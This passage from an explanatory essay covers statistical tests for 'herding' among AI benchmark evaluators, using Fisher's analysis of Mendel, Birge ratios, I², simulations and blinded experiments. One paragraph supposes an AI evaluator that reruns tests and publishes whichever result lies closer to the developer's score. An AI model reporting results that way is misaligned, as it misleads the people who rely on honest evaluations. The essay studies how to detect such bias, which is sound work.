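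Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, added up the squared differences for all of Mendel's experiments. Because he compared them with the theory instead of with their own average, he didn't lose a degree of freedom. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, recalculated the probabilities:

| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Observed chi-square | Chance of a fit at least this close |
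|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.8 | 5% |
| Egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.3 | 5% |
| Variation between single plants | 20 | 12.5 | 10% |
| All experiments | 84 | 41.6 | 0.003% |

Only one row would be striking on its own, but the total is much more striking because nearly every group of experiments fits the theory a little too well. When Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times, only about two simulations in 100,000 fitted the theory as closely as Mendel's data did, so Fisher's method was sound. Fisher concluded that somebody had falsified most of the data, possibly an assistant "who knew too well what was expected".

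Fisher also noticed that some of Mendel's results matched a mistaken prediction. To find out whether a plant was purebred for a dominant trait, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the recessive trait. Each offspring of a hybrid has a 75% chance of showing the dominant trait, so 5.6% of hybrids (0.75¹⁰) will look purebred because all ten offspring show it. Mendel expected 200 of 600 plants to be purebred. Including the misclassified hybrids, about 222 should have looked purebred, but he reported 201. Fisher put the chance of a deviation this far toward Mendel's prediction at one in 29, or one in 444 when he included a later experiment. The second figure is less certain, because Mendel didn't say how many offspring he grew in that experiment, and 15 per plant would explain most of the discrepancy.

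A match with a wrong score can be better evidence of herding than closeness alone. If a developer corrects a published score, an analyst could check whether outside evaluators had reported the same wrong score. The evaluators might have had the same bug as the developer, so the analyst would also have to rerun their evaluations.

Mendel may not have falsified anything. Pires and Branco suppose that he repeated an experiment whenever its result deviated from his theory by an amount expected at most 20% of the time, and reported only the result closer to the theory. The chance of a fit as close as his then rises to about 34%. They estimated the 20% threshold from the same data, with a 90% interval from 9% to 36%. If he had instead repeated 45% of the experiments at random, the chance would be only 3%. Mendel did repeat one experiment because it showed "the greatest departure", but he published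 both results. He also mentioned further experiments without giving their results.

Pires and Branco's proposed rule would roughly halve the variance around the theoretical value. An AI evaluator could apply it using the developer's score as the target, rerunning a test only when the first result looked rather far from that score and publishing whichever result was closer. The lower-tail test would not distinguish this evaluator from one who had invented the score.

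### A false alarm

If ten honest evaluators each average eight runs of the 198-question test, and all use the same questions, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.49 points. The table shows the typical *Q* an analyst would calculate from those scores under three null models.

| Null model | Standard error (points) | Typical *Q* (expected: 9) | Chance of a *Q* this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one run each | 2.9 | 0.25 | 1.5 in a million |
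| Same questions, one run each | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Same questions, average of eight runs | 0.5 | 9 | 56% |

An analyst who used the ordinary standard error would wrongly find overwhelming evidence of herding. An analyst who realised that the evaluators had used the same questions, but didn't realise that they had averaged their runs, would probably accuse them of herding too. Fisher wrote in 1925 that a fit so close that it would occur less than once in a thousand trials disproves a hypothesis as definitely as an equally improbable bad fit, but he warned that such close fits had generally come from "the use of inaccurate formulæ".

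Published results can produce the same false alarm. It is hard to find five comparable scores for one model. GPT-5.4 has four on SWE-bench Pro, but the Center for AI Safety produced two of them, and the scaffolds differed. An analyst can instead add up *Q* over several models, as Fisher did over several experiments. Anthropic and Harbor both published FrontierBench scores for four models, and each pair contributes one degree of freedom:

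| Model | Gap between the scores (points) | *Q* with the ordinary standard error | *Q* with answer noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| Total (expected: 4) | | 0.31 | 3.07 |

With the ordinary standard error for 74 tasks, the chance of a total this low is about 1%. The last column again assumes five attempts per task on each side, with answer noise causing half the variance. These assumptions raise the chance to 45%. This calculation is illustrative, and neither Anthropic nor Harbor has published it. The true share of variance from answer noise is unknown. If it were a quarter, the total would be 6.1, slightly more than expected.

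### The Birge ratio

Physicists often convert *Q* into the *Birge ratio*, named after Raymond Birge, who introduced it in 1932:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{K-1}}$$

The Birge ratio compares the observed spread with the spread that the standard errors predict, so it should be close to 1. *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) notes that when errors are normally distributed, the squared ratio multiplied by its degrees of freedom follows the chi-square distribution, so testing the ratio is the same as testing *Q*. The German economist Wilhelm Lexis introduced an equivalent measure before Birge, as Fisher pointed out in 1925.

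According to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), the Birge ratio is central to the work of two bodies that compile accepted values in physics, CODATA's group on fundamental constants and the Particle Data Group. They need it because the usual error bar of a weighted average depends only on the stated uncertainties, not on how far apart the results are. Multiplying every uncertainty by the ratio makes the results consistent. For 16 measurements of the strength of gravity, *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) gives a ratio of 3.6, which corresponds to a *Q* of about 194, where we would expect 15.

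*Bayesian model selection* (2021) explains that this use assumes scientists have understated their uncertainties. A ratio below 1 may mean that they overstated them, as *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) also recognises. In the false alarm above, the ratio is 0.17 because it was calculated with the ordinary standard error, which is six times too large.

How surprising a low ratio is depends on the number of evaluators. Three independent evaluators would get a ratio of 0.5 or less about 22% of the time, compared with 1.3% for ten and about 0.04% for twenty.

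### Measures that stop at zero

Researchers who combine medical or psychological studies in a *meta-analysis* usually report how much the studies disagree beyond chance. A popular measure is *I*², the estimated share of the variation that comes from real differences between the studies:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(K-1)}{Q}\right)$$

*I*² is a share and can't be negative, so the formula replaces negative values with zero. With ten evaluators, a *Q* of 9 gives an *I*² of 0%. A *Q* of 0.25 would give −3,500%, which also becomes 0%. The reader sees the same figure whether the results vary exactly as much as expected or hardly vary at all.

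Meta-analysts also estimate the variance of the real differences between studies, usually called *τ*², and the standard estimate cannot go below zero for the same reason. Someone looking for herding should therefore ask for *Q* itself, along with the number of results and the standard errors.

### Counting results within a window

Another test counts how many results fall within a fixed distance of some value. Nate Silver used this method on the 2024 swing-state polls. If each of *K* independent results has probability *q* of falling inside the window, the chance that at least *m* of them do is:

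$$P(N \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} q^j (1-q)^{K-j}$$

Suppose eight of ten evaluators get within two questions of the example model's true average of 155. A single run on the same questions scores in that range 64% of the time, so at least eight of ten runs would do so about 24% of the time. An analyst who used the ordinary standard error would put *q*, the chance for a single run, at 33% and the chance of eight or more at about one in 300.

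A window count is easy to explain, and a single outlier can't hide a cluster from it, as it can with *Q*. But it ignores how close the results are within the window. The analyst also has to choose the window before seeing the results, because almost any set of scores contains a tight group that a window could be drawn around afterwards.

In AI evaluations, the natural centre for the window is the developer's published score, which is also affected by chance. If the developer had an unusually good run, most honest evaluators' scores will be further from it, and if the developer's score happens to be average, most will be close. The gaps are therefore not independent, and the formula underestimates how often nearly all or nearly none of the evaluators' scores will fall inside the window. Simulation can account for this dependence.

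### Simulation from question-level data

If evaluators publish the mark on every question in every run, an analyst can simulate the whole set of evaluations:

1. For each question, estimate the model's chance of answering correctly from the repeated runs.
2. Use those chances to generate new marks for every evaluator, with the questions and number of runs that each one used.
3. Score the simulated runs by each evaluator's own rules, and calculate *Q* or the window count.
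4. Repeat this many thousands of times, and count how often the simulated results are at least as close together as the published ones.

A simulation can include details that the formulas leave out, such as skipped questions or a developer who ran the test only once. It also works for scores near 100%, where the bell curve fails. Suppose a strong model has an even chance of answering each of three questions correctly, and its results on the rest never change. Three evaluators who each run the test once will publish identical scores 11% of the time. *Q* is then zero, a result to which the chi-square distribution assigns zero probability.

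With few runs per question, the simulation underestimates answer noise. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly and the analyst has only one run, the estimated chance will be 0% or 100%, and every simulated evaluator will get the same mark on that question. The estimated variance is on average half its true value with two runs and seven eighths with eight. Multiplying it by *m*/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of runs and is at least two, corrects this on average. Without the correction, the simulated scores would be too close together, and the analyst could miss real herding.

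### How many evaluators the tests need

With few evaluators, a test has little power to detect results that agree too closely, even if its null model is correct. The table shows how often a lower-tail test of *Q* at the 5% level would detect reduced variance between evaluators, assuming their scores are still normally distributed.

| Evaluators | Variance is half the expected value | Variance is a quarter of the expected value |
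|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 33% | 85% |
| 20 | 62% | over 99% |

Mendel's supposed rule would produce roughly the first reduction, and evaluators who rerun a test until they come within one standard deviation of a correct published score would produce something close to the second. An analyst would need about 30 evaluators for an 80% chance of detecting a halved variance. Detecting a small difference in variance takes far more data. In one of Fisher's examples from 1925, distinguishing a variance of 1/28 from 1/29 would take about 6,000 observations.

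Mendel's experiments had 84 degrees of freedom, enough to detect a halved variance more than 99% of the time. Adding up *Q* for 20 AI models with five evaluators each gives a similar number, 80. Fisher recommended such sums because they can reveal discrepancies too small to notice in any single value.

However, pooling results across AI models also magnifies mistakes in the null model. If the analyst's standard errors are 20% too large, a test of five honest evaluators on one AI model will wrongly find underdispersion 9% of the time instead of 5%. With 20 AI models, it will do so 72% of the time. Analysts can't easily rule out errors of that size, because the share of answer noise varies widely between AI models and tests.

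### Differences that hide herding

Real differences between evaluators can hide herding completely. In the earlier example where half the evaluators used favourable settings and half used unfavourable ones, their eight-run averages had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If herding removed two thirds of that spread, 0.53 points would remain. A null model with only answer noise predicts 0.49, so ten evaluators would typically have a *Q* of about 10.6, slightly more than the expected 9, and the test would not detect the herding.

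The analyst could add the expected differences between harnesses to the null model, but would need to know how large they are. An estimate based on scores that evaluators had already adjusted would be too small, and the test would still miss the herding. One team could get a better estimate by running the model in every evaluator's harness.

A change in the model itself can have a similar effect. Pollsters have this problem because voters change their minds during a campaign. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) let voters' preferences drift from day to day and used the election result as the endpoint. They found that methods that model changing preferences less flexibly overestimate the excess variation between polls by a factor of two to three.

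AI developers sometimes update an online model without changing its name. If evaluators test the model in different months, the update adds spread to their results, which could hide herding. An analyst who uses those results to estimate normal variation will also expect too much spread among evaluations from a single week, and may mistake their agreement for herding. To avoid both errors, evaluators need to record the exact model version and the date of each run.

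### Do results move towards the published number?

A low *Q* can't distinguish herding from shared design, but timing sometimes can. AAPOR compared each 2024 poll with the averages of other firms' polls before and after its release. For poll *i*, with result *x<sub>i</sub>*, that amounts to calculating:

$$D_i = |x_i - \bar{x}_{\text{earlier}}| - |x_i - \bar{x}_{\text{later}}|$$

Herding towards recent polls should make *D* negative on average, while shared methods should leave it near zero.

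This test needs many results with known dates. AI evaluations rarely provide them, and usually one number, the developer's, comes before all the others. An analyst could instead ask an evaluator to rerun their final setup many times, then compare the published score with the average of the reruns. Across many models, the analyst would estimate *β* in:

$$\text{published} - \text{rerun average} = \beta\,(\text{developer's score} - \text{rerun average}) + \text{chance}$$

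If the evaluator ignored the developer's score, *β* should be about zero. A bug or loophole shared with the developer would affect the published score and the reruns equally, so it wouldn't create a false sign of herding. If the evaluator reran each test until the score came within one standard deviation of the developer's, and the developer's score was one standard deviation too high, *β* would be about 0.7. With 20 models, and single runs by both the developer and the evaluator, the standard error of *β* would be about 0.22, small enough to detect an effect of that size.

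An evaluator who publishes the best of several runs will also report a score above their rerun average. To distinguish this from anchoring, the analyst needs models for which the developer's score is below the evaluator's rerun average. For those models, anchoring should pull the published score down, whereas choosing the best run should still push it up. The rerun test can't detect an evaluator who changed the prompt until the score matched the developer's, because the reruns would use the changed prompt too. Detecting that requires the scores from before and after each change.

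### Does the spread shrink over time?

If evaluators herd towards an emerging consensus, early results should vary more than later ones. An analyst can test this by dividing the variance of the early results by that of the later ones and comparing the ratio with an *F* distribution. To be significant at the 5% level, the ratio must be at least 6.4 with five results in each group, or 2.2 with twenty.

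The spread can also shrink for reasons other than herding. Later evaluators may average more runs, use a harness that has become standard, or benefit from bug fixes. The analyst has to account for these before treating a significant ratio as a sign of herding.

The test can also miss herding if every outside evaluator sees the developer's score first. Early results may then be as close together as later ones, leaving no independent early group for comparison. Evaluations that outsiders complete before a model's release could serve as that group, as long as the developer hasn't told them its own scores.

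### Do blinded evaluators differ more?

An experiment would provide the clearest evidence. An organiser could give evaluators the same model, questions and instructions, and randomly choose which of them see the developer's score. Both groups would share any faults in the design, so if the evaluators who saw the score agreed more closely, seeing it would be the likely cause.

Measuring spread in this way takes many evaluations. Each group would need more than 50 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved variance at the 5% level, or about 15 if seeing the score reduced the variance to a quarter. Each evaluator can test several models, so two groups of five who each tested 13 models would provide almost as much information as two groups of 50 who each tested one. Evaluators would also have to remain blinded throughout.

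A more efficient experiment would use a false target, with evaluators agreeing beforehand that they might be deceived. The organiser could give one group a false developer's score, set two standard deviations above the true value, and give the other group no score. If each evaluator in the first group reran the test until the result fell within one standard deviation of the false score, the group's results would average 1.5 standard deviations too high. Six evaluators in each group would usually be enough to detect a shift that large. If nobody anchored on the false score, the two groups' averages should differ only by chance.

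### Direct evidence and the data it would require

No study appears to have published the result of any of these herding tests on AI evaluations. Direct evidence would require evaluators to publish more than a score and an error bar:

| Data | What an analyst could do with it |
|---|---|
| The score of every run | Estimate answer noise and compare it with the spread between evaluators |
| The mark on every question in every run | Simulate the evaluations, including repeated questions and failed runs |
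| Prompt, temperature, harness version, host and any AI judge | Decide how much variation to expect from different setups |
| Exact model version and test dates | Separate changes in the model from differences between evaluators |
| The first complete score, and the scores before and after each fix | Check whether corrections moved the result towards a known number |
| The date on which the evaluator first saw another score | Identify independent results and test the effect of publication order |
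| Completed evaluations that remained unpublished | Look for results that evaluators withheld because they disagreed with others |

Most of this would be easy to store, since each mark is a single 1 or 0. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret could replace them with code numbers, as long as everyone who used a question gave it the same code. Evaluators could publish the marks from safety tests even if the prompts and answers were too dangerous to release.

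Unpublished evaluations are harder to collect. AAPOR acknowledges that its investigation covered only public polls, that many private polls were never released, and that some of those released may have been chosen to support a story. Evaluators could address this by registering each evaluation before they start, with the model version, planned number of runs and rules for reruns, then recording whether they published the result. Analysts could then count the missing results, even without seeing the scores.
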